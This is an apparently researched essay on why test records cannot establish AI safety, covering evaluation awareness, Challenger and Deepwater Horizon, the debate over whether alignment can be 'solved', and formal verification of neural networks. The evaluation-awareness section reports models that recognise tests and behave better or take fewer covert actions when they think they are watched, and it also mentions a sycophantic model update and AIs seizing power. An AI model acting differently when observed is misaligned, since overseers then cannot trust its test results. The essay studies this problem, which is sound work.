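The formulas assume that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the tests resemble real use. All three assumptions are hard to satisfy in AI testing.

Test questions are often variations of one another. If a developer writes 100 questions and has a program rephrase each one 100 times, the test nominally has 10,000 trials. But if the chatbot handles every version of a question the same way, the developer has effectively run only 100 trials, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Failures in use are not independent either, because once one person finds wording that gets round a model's safety training, thousands of others can copy it.

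The system also changes, often because somebody is trying to improve it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing one fault may introduce another, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because people find the frequent faults first. In some large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A developer who retrains a chatbot after a bad answer has a different chatbot, and must judge how much of the old record still applies.

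Littlewood and Strigini observe that a program's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another. This problem is worse for general-purpose AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that the range of possible inputs is effectively unbounded, so no finite set of tests can cover it. The paper also says that alignment lacks the base rates, well-defined failures and stable conditions that make aviation's one-in-a-billion figure meaningful.

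Faster computers do not remove these doubts. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that engineers could simulate enormous numbers of tests, but would then have to trust the equipment that runs the tests and whatever decides if each result is correct. At a minute per answer, one person working nonstop would need about 5,700 years to check three billion answers, so the developer would probably use another AI model. If that model misses half the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the two models share a blind spot, as Knight and Leveson's programs often did, at least one kind of dangerous answer may go undetected however many tests are run.

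### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a brake pedal, an AI model may also be able to tell that somebody is testing it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) defines *evaluation awareness* as a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is part of an evaluation and not real use. It cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models distinguished transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use much better than chance.

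Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they remark that a request looks like a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared runs with and without such a remark on 52 prompts. The refusal rate was 63.3 per cent with the remark and 36.3 per cent without it. This is a large gap, but it doesn't show that recognising a test causes refusals. The most blatantly harmful requests may both look most like tests and get the most refusals.

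Experiments that interfere with the model can separate the two explanations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several of them, and they disagree:

- Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) altered the written reasoning of open models to change whether it mentioned a test, then let the models continue. It made little difference to their answers.
- Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such remarks did cause extra refusals in one model, Kimi K2.5, on a safety benchmark called FORTRESS.
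- Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions because they had reasoned that they were being evaluated. Training against scheming may therefore have looked more successful than it was.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured. The size of this awareness's effect on behaviour evidently depends on the model and the test, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every safety score.

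The developer also can't simply discard the runs in which the model mentions a test. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), whose work Großmann cites, gave models extra training on texts that describe how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the models did this without ever saying that they thought they were being tested.

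Researchers have therefore started to look inside the models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed some internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training. When they suppressed one associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on its suspicion that the situation was not real.

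Anthropic researchers have also built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. They report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online journal, that it finds unspoken suspicion of being tested more often in evaluations than in real traffic, and less often when they make the evaluations more realistic. They cannot check the tool's output against the model's actual beliefs, which nobody can observe. But their result suggests that developers can at least reduce such suspicion by making tests more realistic.

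More tests of the same kind would not help. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in ten million answers when it detects signs of a test, and once in a thousand when it does not. Three billion trials with such signs would measure the first rate very precisely, but they would not measure the second.

### Quiet years

A clean record can also change the people who run the system. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Shuttles had flown 24 earlier missions without losing a crew.

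Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. They found more damage after later flights and responded in much the same way, each time with more successful flights behind them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from their own standards as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it. Her account is disturbing partly because the engineers were mostly following NASA's rules.

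The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch temperature so far. Their managers overruled them, and Challenger took off at about 36°F (2°C). A count of successful missions would not have shown that all four of the coldest earlier launches had damaged the rings, compared with only three of the twenty or so warmer ones.

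The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The 24 safe flights before the accident were little help in judging which estimate was right. The chance of such a run was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and nearly 100 per cent if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers' estimate by odds of only about five to four. The record was still decent evidence that the risk was below 1 in 10, since at that level there would have been only an 8 per cent chance of 24 safe flights. Over the whole programme, two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in the loss of the shuttle, or about 1 in 68.

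The safety record of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, measured injuries to workers rather than the risk of a blowout. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury (one that keeps somebody off work). That day the crew tested whether the well was sealed and got an abnormal pressure reading, but they accepted an explanation that let them carry on. That evening the well blew out, and the explosion and fire killed eleven people.

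Seven years without a lost-time injury was a good record for a rig where more than a hundred people did heavy work. For events spread over time, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/T on the yearly rate after T years without one, so the crew could say with that confidence that lost-time injuries happened less often than once every 2.3 years. But the record covered injuries such as falls and crushed fingers, and was very little evidence of whether the crew could control the well. Even seven years without a blowout would have shown, with the same confidence, only that blowouts happened less often than once every 2.3 years.

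## Is it a category error to say that alignment is solved?

Some writers on AI think it is a category mistake to say that alignment is solved, because alignment is not the sort of thing anyone can solve. On this view, no evidence could support a developer's announcement that it had solved alignment. This is more radical than the objection a statistician could make, that the developer's years without an accident are too short a record. A longer record or a better kind of evidence might one day satisfy the statistician.

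### The visitor who could not find the university

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term and illustrated it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) with a foreigner who visits Oxford or Cambridge. The visitor sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums, laboratories and offices, then asks where the university is. Somebody has to explain that the university is the way everything he has already seen is organised. His mistake is to put the university in the same category as the buildings, though he may be right about every building he saw.

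In another of Ryle's examples, a foreigner watching his first cricket match can see who bowls and who keeps wicket, but not whose job it is to contribute the famous team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do all their jobs. This example is close to Hollnagel's idea that "safely" describes how people carry out an activity. A hospital manager who thought the safety department produced safety while the wards produced health care would be making the same mistake as the foreigner.

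The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* contrasts the category mistake "the number two is blue" with the arithmetic error "2 + 2 = 5". It is hard to imagine what the world would have to be like for the number two to be blue. Ryle considered such sentences absurd rather than false. Philosophers still disagree about whether they mean anything at all, and nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a category mistake.

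One useful sign of a category error is that it still sounds odd when negated. "The number two isn't blue" is nearly as odd as "the number two is blue". But "alignment is not solved" is ordinary English. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, used it as the title of a post in January 2026 and added underneath that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He evidently meant the title as a claim that could have been false.

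This test isn't decisive, because the mistakes that interested Ryle most don't sound odd. People who use a word correctly in daily life make these mistakes when they think abstractly. His main target was the belief that the mind is a ghostly thing inside the body, which by his account had misled educated people for three centuries. So "alignment is solved" could still be a category mistake, but its critics need an argument to show that it is.

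### Marriages, alliances and central banks

Nate Sharpe argues in *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, a 2025 post, that alignment is probably not something that can be solved once. He says that expecting a paper called "Alignment is All You Need" to solve the problem permanently, once everyone implements it, is like expecting a paper on how to achieve "Permanent Marital Bliss". Spouses change, and a good marriage lasts because they keep renegotiating it. Parents also have to keep adjusting, since a twelve-year-old who seems well behaved may be hiding their browsing history, and central banks never finish managing an economy.

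Sharpe thinks that people who hope to solve alignment are making two assumptions. One is that they can reduce the aims of an AI, and of whoever it is supposed to be aligned with, to a definite list. He goes through the candidates for "whoever" and finds something wrong with each:

- Individual users may want harmful things, or may simply like flattery. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model that had become sycophantic, though many users rated it highly.
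- Shareholders want profit, often at other people's expense.
- Majorities sometimes oppress minorities.
- An AI company's staff are few and unrepresentative.
- Nobody has managed to specify an objective morality, and if people relied on an AI to discover one, they would have no way to check its answer unless they already trusted it.

The other assumption is that both the AI and its target will stay as they are.

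These are good reasons to expect alignment to be difficult and to need upkeep, but some of Sharpe's own examples count against calling it a category mistake to say that alignment is solved. He mentions that about 40 per cent of marriages end in divorce, and that a few alliances, such as Monaco's with France, have proved permanent and stable. He treats these alliances as outliers that depend on very unequal power or unusual geography. But if permanence were a category mistake, like a blue number, there could be no outliers, and it would make no sense to measure how often relationships fail. If any permanent alliances exist, the phrase "permanent alliance" makes sense, and the worry is that relations between people and AI are unlikely to turn out that way.

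The comparison with marriage also depends heavily on the word "permanent". A couple who stopped quarrelling about money when they opened separate bank accounts may well say that they have solved that problem, without meaning that marriage is a task they have completed.

*Non-termination* makes the charge more bluntly, calling talk of solving alignment a category error because AI risk is a condition for people to manage indefinitely. (LessWrong, a discussion forum, automatically rejected the post under its rule against work that relies on a language model.) The post argues that safeguards decay gradually, as human approval becomes a ritual and regulators give way to economic pressure. It predicts, among other things, that alignment methods will work at first but need continual revision. It concedes that durable, self-maintaining alignment mechanisms would weaken its case.

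That concession is admirable, but it is inconsistent with the charge of a category error. No discovery about Oxford could show that the university was a separate building after all. If observations could count against the claim that alignment never lasts, the claim is a forecast about how AI and institutions will behave, and it may be a good one.

The post also argues against calling perpetual maintenance the solution, because the problem still never enters a solved state and calling maintenance a fix invites complacency. Complacency is a real danger, as on the Deepwater Horizon, which exploded while managers were aboard to celebrate its seven-year safety record. But a statement that is dangerous to make can still be meaningful, or even true.

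### Is alignment a process?

A more scholarly route to the same conclusion is to define alignment as a process. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 research papers and analysed 85 of them in full. They found that definitions of value alignment were "diverse and often shallow", and that some papers gave none. They propose defining it as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that aims to express abstract values and put them into practice in many different settings. This also requires managing the cognitive limits of both people and machines, and balancing the conflicting demands of groups with different values.

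This is a sensible description of the work, but it is weaker as evidence that alignment cannot be a state, because McKinlay and colleagues set out to model alignment as a process. A single researcher sorted the passages into themes, and the search covered only computer science papers published up to November 2023. The main reason a definition cannot settle the matter is that English uses "alignment" for both the work and its result. "Construction" likewise can mean the building of a bridge or the finished bridge.

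If alignment is a process, as McKinlay and colleagues define it, "alignment is solved" sounds wrong, because people do not solve processes. But an engineer who calls a model aligned because it matches its target is using the word in its other sense, and is not making a category error. Even the process has an aim, so one can ask how far the people involved have achieved it.

Two papers give further reasons to expect alignment work to continue. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that developers cannot align a model once and for all by giving it rules, because something has to interpret the rules in every new case, and people disagree about how to apply even a text that looks clear. *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026) rejects the idea that an AI is simply aligned or not. It separately considers whether the AI and its user understand each other's intentions, keep making progress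 on the task, and agree on which route to take.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) considers "fair process" views, on which an AI may count as aligned even if people still disagree about values, as long as they chose its objectives through an inclusive, transparent and fair procedure. The paper argues that this is not enough, because agreeing on a procedure does not remove the other sources of misalignment. It therefore calls for institutions that can keep adapting as models and society change.

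All of this could be true and alignment could still be a state. A judge has to interpret the law afresh in every case and can still be fair. Height is a matter of degree, but a child can still be tall enough to ride a roller coaster.

### The argument in four lines

None of these writers sets out the argument in full. With the help of Hollnagel's slogan that safety is something a system does, it would go roughly like this:

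1. Safety is an activity.
2. Nobody can achieve an activity once and for all.
3. Alignment is a kind of safety.
4. So nobody can achieve alignment once and for all.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, but all three of them are shakier than they look.

**Is safety an activity?** The international aviation definition treats safety as a state that a continuing process maintains. Ryle's own work supports this reading. In *The Concept of Mind* he distinguishes task verbs, such as "treat" and "hunt", from achievement verbs, such as "cure" and "find". Someone who uses an achievement verb is claiming a result as well as an effort. A doctor who has treated a patient all week has cured him only if he is well again.

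Ryle points out that some achievements last a long time, though people tend to think of them as sudden, like finding a thimble. A person can keep a secret, hold an enemy at bay or stay in the lead. He also lists "safeguard" among the achievement verbs. The air traffic controller performs a task when she instructs her pilots, and keeping the aircraft apart is an achievement of this lasting kind.

Ryle also noticed that adverbs of effort apply to tasks but not to achievements. A doctor can treat a patient assiduously but cannot cure him assiduously. Similarly, a developer can monitor a model vigilantly but cannot solve alignment vigilantly. People who insist that alignment takes vigilance may therefore disagree less than they think with people who hope to solve it, since the first group is talking about the task and the second about the result.

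**Can anyone achieve an activity once and for all?** Nobody achieves jogging, but people who jog become fit, and they are still fit when sitting down. Fitness is what philosophers call a *disposition*, a readiness to do certain things in certain circumstances. Ryle's example is a man who knows French. He knows it even while asleep, because saying that he knows it means saying what he would do if, for instance, somebody handed him a French newspaper.

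Honesty works in much the same way. An honest accountant is honest even when nobody is asking her anything. If a client suggests a false invoice, she refuses, and she may have to refuse again the next day. She will never finish exercising her honesty, but it would be strange to say she is not yet honest. A model's alignment could be a similar disposition, defined by what it would do across a range of requests, most of which nobody has made yet.

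Dispositions can also disappear. Rubber can lose its elasticity, and an accountant's character can change. Because something can have a disposition without keeping it forever, the argument's conclusion has to include the words "once and for all". Without them, the conclusion would be that nobody can achieve alignment, which does not follow.

The weakest premise is probably that alignment is a kind of safety. Alignment is a relation between an AI system and a target, while safety concerns what happens to people and the things they care about. A model with murderous aims endangers nobody if it sits on a disconnected computer that no one ever switches on. And an aligned AI can contribute to harm. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers who are about to give up because the system they are attacking runs on unfamiliar software. An aligned AI explains how the software is organised, interprets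 some logs and adapts some existing code. Each request is permissible by itself, and the AI does what its makers intended throughout, but the attack succeeds.

If alignment is not a kind of safety, Hollnagel's claim about safety does not automatically apply to it. Alignment would be a kind of safety if it were defined as the safety of the whole society in which AI operates, but most developers don't mean that when they call a model aligned.

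### Ill-defined, unsolvable and insufficient

Großmann makes the most thorough case against the hope of solving alignment. He begins with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. He argues that this demand assumes people could solve it once and then safely carry on. He counters that alignment is not well defined, that it is not solvable where people do define it, and that solving it would not be enough. He prefers McKinlay and colleagues' definition of alignment as a process.

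Großmann says that human values do not provide one stable target for defining alignment. They differ between people and change over time, and AI may change them too. If chatbots gradually made people more comfortable with AI acting on its own, people would judge later chatbots by standards that the earlier ones had loosened. He calls this *performative target shift*.

He also warns against judging whether a system was aligned by how things turned out. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its makers would presumably have been delighted. If Transformers later did terrible harm, someone who judged by results would have to say that the AI had been misaligned all along, even though it had done just what its makers wanted. Großmann concludes that people must fix the target in advance.

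This part of Großmann's case comes closest to a category error. But "the model is aligned" seems incomplete in the way that "Anna is taller" is. Once somebody says whom Anna is taller than, the sentence is true or false. Großmann accepts that people can sometimes complete the claim about alignment too, for instance by requiring an agent to take only actions from an approved list.

His argument that alignment is unsolvable starts from a target of this kind. He says that even with such a target, nobody can generally guarantee that a complex model will meet it in open-ended use. He cites mathematical limits on verification and evidence that training and monitoring leave gaps. He adds that the mathematical limits concern the worst case, and that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. These are claims about difficulty, and to prove that a task is too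 hard for any general method, one must first be able to say what success would be. A category error, such as trying to paint the number two blue, needs no proof that it is computationally hard.

Großmann argues that alignment is insufficient by supposing that an individual system is aligned and asking what could still go wrong. One of his examples is a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues (2018). When a program sends more police to an area, they record more crime there, which leads the program to send still more police. This feedback loop can escalate even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. He also cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who compared single AI systems with teams of AI agents, all built from models that Anthropic trained to follow its written principles. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at following the ethical principles.

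Großmann infers that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a group of aligned agents may not be an aligned group. He admits that no study he cites on this point established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The point is still plausible, and human organisations offer plenty of support for it. But individual alignment can be insufficient only if an individual agent can be aligned, so the point does not show that calling an agent aligned is a category error. Similarly, good brakes do not make a car safe if the driver is drunk, but it still makes sense to call the brakes good.

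Großmann can consistently argue both that nobody will find a general solution to alignment and that one would not make society safe anyway. If he is right, a government that waits for the solution before strengthening its institutions is seriously mistaken about what to expect and what to rely on, rather than about the meaning of a word.

### What Carlsmith means by solving it

Großmann assumes that solving alignment means solving it once and for all, but not everyone who wants to solve it has that in mind. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a much more limited definition, built from two goals. He uses "safety" only for avoiding a *loss of control*, by which he means that AIs have "gone rogue". They seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, on such a scale that they end up dominating the planet while people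 are sidelined or dead. Voluntarily handing power to AIs does not count as a loss of control, though it may be a bad idea.

The other goal is access to the main benefits of *superintelligent* AI, meaning AI that is vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. The goal requires only access, so a society that could use such AI to cure cancer but chooses not to has still reached it.

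People fail on the alignment problem, by this account, if they lose control. If they do not, there are three possibilities:

- They *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent AI agents. Carlsmith wrote in early 2025 that this was what humanity was doing, though perhaps not for much longer.
- They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but do not become able to draw safely on the agents' main beneficial capabilities. They might dare to use them only for mathematics, or only in a very restrictive environment.
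- They *solve* it if they build such agents, keep control, gain access to the main benefits, and become able to get the agents to use their main beneficial capabilities safely and as well as they can.

People who avoid or handle the problem may still get the benefits, perhaps from narrower AIs or enhanced human brains. Carlsmith calls it "victory" when people keep control and get the benefits. He calls it "costly non-failure" when they keep control without the benefits, an outcome he would accept if necessary.

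Solving the problem in this sense does not require the AIs to share anyone's values. Carlsmith also declines to build in any of five stricter standards, which other people often have in mind:

| Standard | What it requires | Why Carlsmith does not require it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | Being able to move safely to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build | People can get help with this from the first safe superintelligences |
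| Fully competitive safety | Doing so while keeping up with even extremely incautious rivals | It is enough to be competitive with the rivals who actually exist |
| Permanent safety | Being secure from loss of control for ever | It tries to control the future too much |
| Near-term safety | No loss of control for, say, the first few decades of superintelligence | It depends on much besides the technical problem, such as how other developers behave |
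| Complete alignment | AIs that fully share the values people would endorse after ideal reflection | AIs could be safe and useful without it if people can restrict and correct them |

This makes "solved" a weaker claim than it sounds. Carlsmith acknowledges that one developer could solve the problem too late, when another developer's rogue AI was already loose in the world. Reporting only that the problem had been solved would then be badly misleading. On his definition, solving the problem means gaining an ability, which does not guarantee results. People could therefore solve the problem and later fail on it, though he grants that this sounds strange.

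Carlsmith argues that people who seek permanent safety are trying to "grip too hard", wanting more security and control over the future than they should. One practical reason he gives is that people today cannot work out how to make every later generation of AI safe, while their successors may have help from safe, superintelligent AI. If that AI, trying its hardest, could not find a safe way to build still more powerful AI, people today would not have found one either.

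The other part is ethical. Strong central control might stabilise the world, but Carlsmith finds some forms of it frightening in themselves. He also thinks AIs may matter morally, in which case a permanent system for controlling them could be a permanent injustice. "It is not for us to solve the whole future," he writes, and he applies this to indirect schemes for guaranteeing that later people or AIs get things right. He would rather leave them in a good position to do their part.

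This may not be cautious enough, since people might never recover from a loss of control. Carlsmith says the world could be permanently safe if people knew how to build ever more powerful AI safely, or if they had stopped building more powerful AI. So he does not treat permanent safety as meaningless, but he thinks it is the wrong thing to demand.

### Three things "solved" can mean

Ryle thought that category confusions often arise because a word's meaning changes between settings without anyone noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains that he meant closely related uses, which are easy to mix up, rather than puns such as the two sorts of bank. "Solved" seems to be such a word, since people use it for a known method, for a property verified in a particular model, and for a permanent condition of the world.

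Scurvy is a solved problem because people know how to prevent and cure it. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sick sailors into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Doctors now know that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. The human body cannot make the vitamin, so a person who stops eating it will fall ill within a few months. People still consider scurvy solved, even though the work of growing, shipping and eating fruit and vegetables never ends.

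Alignment would be solved in this sense if researchers had a procedure that reliably produced models aligned with a given target. Developers might have to apply it again to every new model and check the results each time. Leike seems to mean roughly this when he calls alignment solvable. "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved," he told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, adding that people had to keep doing the work. Someone who announced today that such a procedure existed might be wrong, but would not be making a category error.

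The later history of scurvy is a warning, though. In the 1860s the Royal Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, whose juice contained much less vitamin C. Steamships had made most voyages so short that hardly anyone noticed. Polar explorers who later spent many months without fresh food developed scurvy despite carrying lime juice. The Navy had used a method that worked without knowing why, so it could not tell which changes would matter. A developer whose training method aligns this year's models may be in the same position when the next ones are built differently.

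When "alignment is solved" refers to a verified property, the claim is about one frozen model and one stated specification. The model either meets the specification or does not, even if nobody can find out which. So the claim is not a category error in this sense either, and under Großmann's allowance for narrow objectives, some claims of this kind could be true.

People can easily move from such a claim to one about a method. In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a post called *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". The title and the remark are consistent, just as a doctor may have cured every patient on her ward and still have no idea how to treat a more severe form of the disease. "Alignment is solved" is therefore a poor way to report good results from one model. A clearer report would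 name the model and the target, and describe the conditions in which the results hold.

The charge of category error has real force only when "alignment" means a permanent condition of the world. Sharpe's imaginary paper could contain a method or a proof about a model, but it could not itself be the lasting good behaviour of AI systems in a changing world, just as Lind's book on scurvy could not itself feed a sailor. A minister who read the paper and closed the office that monitors AI would be confusing two of Ryle's kinds of achievement, treating one that must be sustained, like keeping a secret, as one that is complete once it happens, like finding a thimble. Sharpe is right to warn against this category mistake.

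Even so, a permanent condition is not impossible by definition. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and countries stopped vaccinating the public because the virus was no longer spreading anywhere. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still have to guard their samples, but the declaration was credible because people had removed almost everything that could bring the disease back. AI developers, by contrast, release new models every few weeks. If one of them declared the world permanently safe from AI, people would understand the claim but have very little reason to believe it.

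## Which properties of an AI model can be settled once and for all?

If somebody proves that a frozen model never gives a certain output for a certain range of inputs, the theorem will still be true in ten years. This is probably the best reason to doubt that AI safety is purely a continuing process, like air traffic control. But the properties people know how to prove are seldom the ones they worry about most.

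### A proof small enough to do by hand

A *specification* is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do, and *formal verification* is a mathematical proof that the system meets it for every input in a stated range. Most of today's AI models are *neural networks*, which pass numbers through layers of simple units. One common unit, the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves other numbers alone. Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

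f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the specification requires the output to stay between 0 and 2. Nobody can test every input, because there are infinitely many. *Interval arithmetic* covers them all at once by finding the lowest and highest value that each step could produce:

- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU;
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1;
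- f therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

This proves, without running the network, that f is never above 2, but it doesn't prove that f is never below 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two ReLUs sharing their inputs, so it allows x₁ + x₂ to be 0 while x₁ − x₂ is 1, which could happen only if x₂ were negative.

Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, both ReLUs leave their numbers alone, and f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.
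- If x₁ is less than x₂, the second ReLU gives 0, and f = x₁ + x₂.

Neither result can be negative, so f never is.

If someone uses the same network with inputs as high as 3, the output can reach 6, at x₁ = x₂ = 3. The theorem that f never exceeds 2 for inputs between 0 and 1 is still true, but it no longer covers this use. The other theorem still applies because its proof assumes only that the inputs are not negative. Anyone can work out which theorem still applies by reading the two proofs, but not by reading a record of successful tests.

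A designer who wanted the upper limit to hold everywhere could build it into the network. The network g = f − ReLU(f − 2) gives the same output as f when f is at most 2, and gives 2 when f is higher. Leveson would presumably approve, since the designer has removed the hazard instead of asking somebody to watch for it. But the cap guarantees only that the output stays within the limit, so if the right answer at x₁ = x₂ = 3 was 6, g gets it wrong.

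### Why the cases multiply

The example needed only two cases because the first ReLU never received a negative number. In general, each ReLU can be on (passing its number through) or off (giving zero), so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. With 300 ReLUs, that is up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Even so, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved theorems about networks of that size. The 45 networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and picks one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The Reluplex program splits on a ReLU only when it has to, and many ReLUs turn out not to matter. Proving one property for 41 of the networks took about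 1.5 million splits, an average of roughly 37,000 each.

Katz and colleagues showed, for instance, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the engineers planned to retrain the network.

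The same paper contains the best-known theorem about why this is hard. It concerns the question of whether a given ReLU network has any input that satisfies a given set of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn a type of logic puzzle into such a network. The puzzle is a list of requirements like "A or B or C", and the solver has to find a choice of true and false that meets all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

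1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. Adding up these expressions and asking whether the total can equal the number of requirements is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

This makes the problem *NP-complete*. A method that was fast for every network would also be fast for every such puzzle, and for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast general method. But the theorem is about the worst case. The proof uses networks built to encode puzzles, so it does not show that a network trained to fly a drone is equally hard to check, or that every property of it is.

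### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) uses results like this to argue that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable all at once if alignment means behaving properly on every possible input. A *sound* verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a *complete* one never rejects an aligned system, and a *tractable* one has a running time that stays manageable as models grow. Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of these properties. For example, one that approves everything is complete and tractable.

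For ordinary networks, Agarwal relies on Katz and colleagues' theorem. For systems that can run any computer program, the question becomes *undecidable*, meaning no procedure can always answer it, however long it runs. Agarwal exempts deployed language models, though people who say that alignment is undecidable often leave this out. These models read a limited amount of text at a time and store numbers with limited precision, so some procedure could eventually answer any exact yes-or-no question about their outputs.

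A check that is certain to finish eventually may still finish too late. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a chessboard to illustrate how a finite problem can be impractical to solve, and argues that some specifications, though not all, would defeat any practical verifier even for finite machines. Großmann cites a more pessimistic result by Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), who showed that the memory needed to check even simple properties of a simplified Transformer can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

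Agarwal also gives a statistical argument, which is weaker than it looks. A simple example is a model that outputs 1 when its input is above some threshold and 0 otherwise, and that counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A model with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two numbers. A verifier that tests no input in that gap cannot tell them apart, so to avoid ever certifying a misaligned model, it must reject some aligned ones.

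This is correct for a verifier that can only supply inputs and look at outputs. Someone with access to the weights could read the threshold directly. The two-ReLU proof likewise covered infinitely many inputs without trying any of them. Agarwal's statistical theorem therefore limits what outsiders can verify through a chat window, which gives them a good reason to ask for the weights. It does not limit a developer who already has them.

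Agarwal's experiment has a similar weakness. It used a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. Interval arithmetic certified a smaller box covering 49 per cent of the square but failed at 64 per cent. It also failed in the worked example, but succeeded there after the problem was split into cases. Each of the 32 ReLUs switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a square into at most 529 pieces, so a computer could check every piece almost instantly. The check might well show that the property is false, since the trained network was right at only 95 per cent of the points on a test grid, but that would also settle the question.

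With thousands of inputs instead of two, there are soon too many pieces to check, so a machine that can certify every model against every specification is unlikely. Many proofs about a particular model and a particular property may still be possible, especially if the developer designed the model with the proof in mind.

### What people have actually verified

Researchers compare their verification tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines a refined form of interval arithmetic with splitting into cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in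 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

That is 94 per cent, but the tasks vary enormously:

| Network | Number of weights | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences sent to a chatbot | about 4,000 | The classification stays the same for nearby points |
| Collision avoidance for drones | about 13,000 | The network gives suitable advisories in stated situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 |
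| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture |

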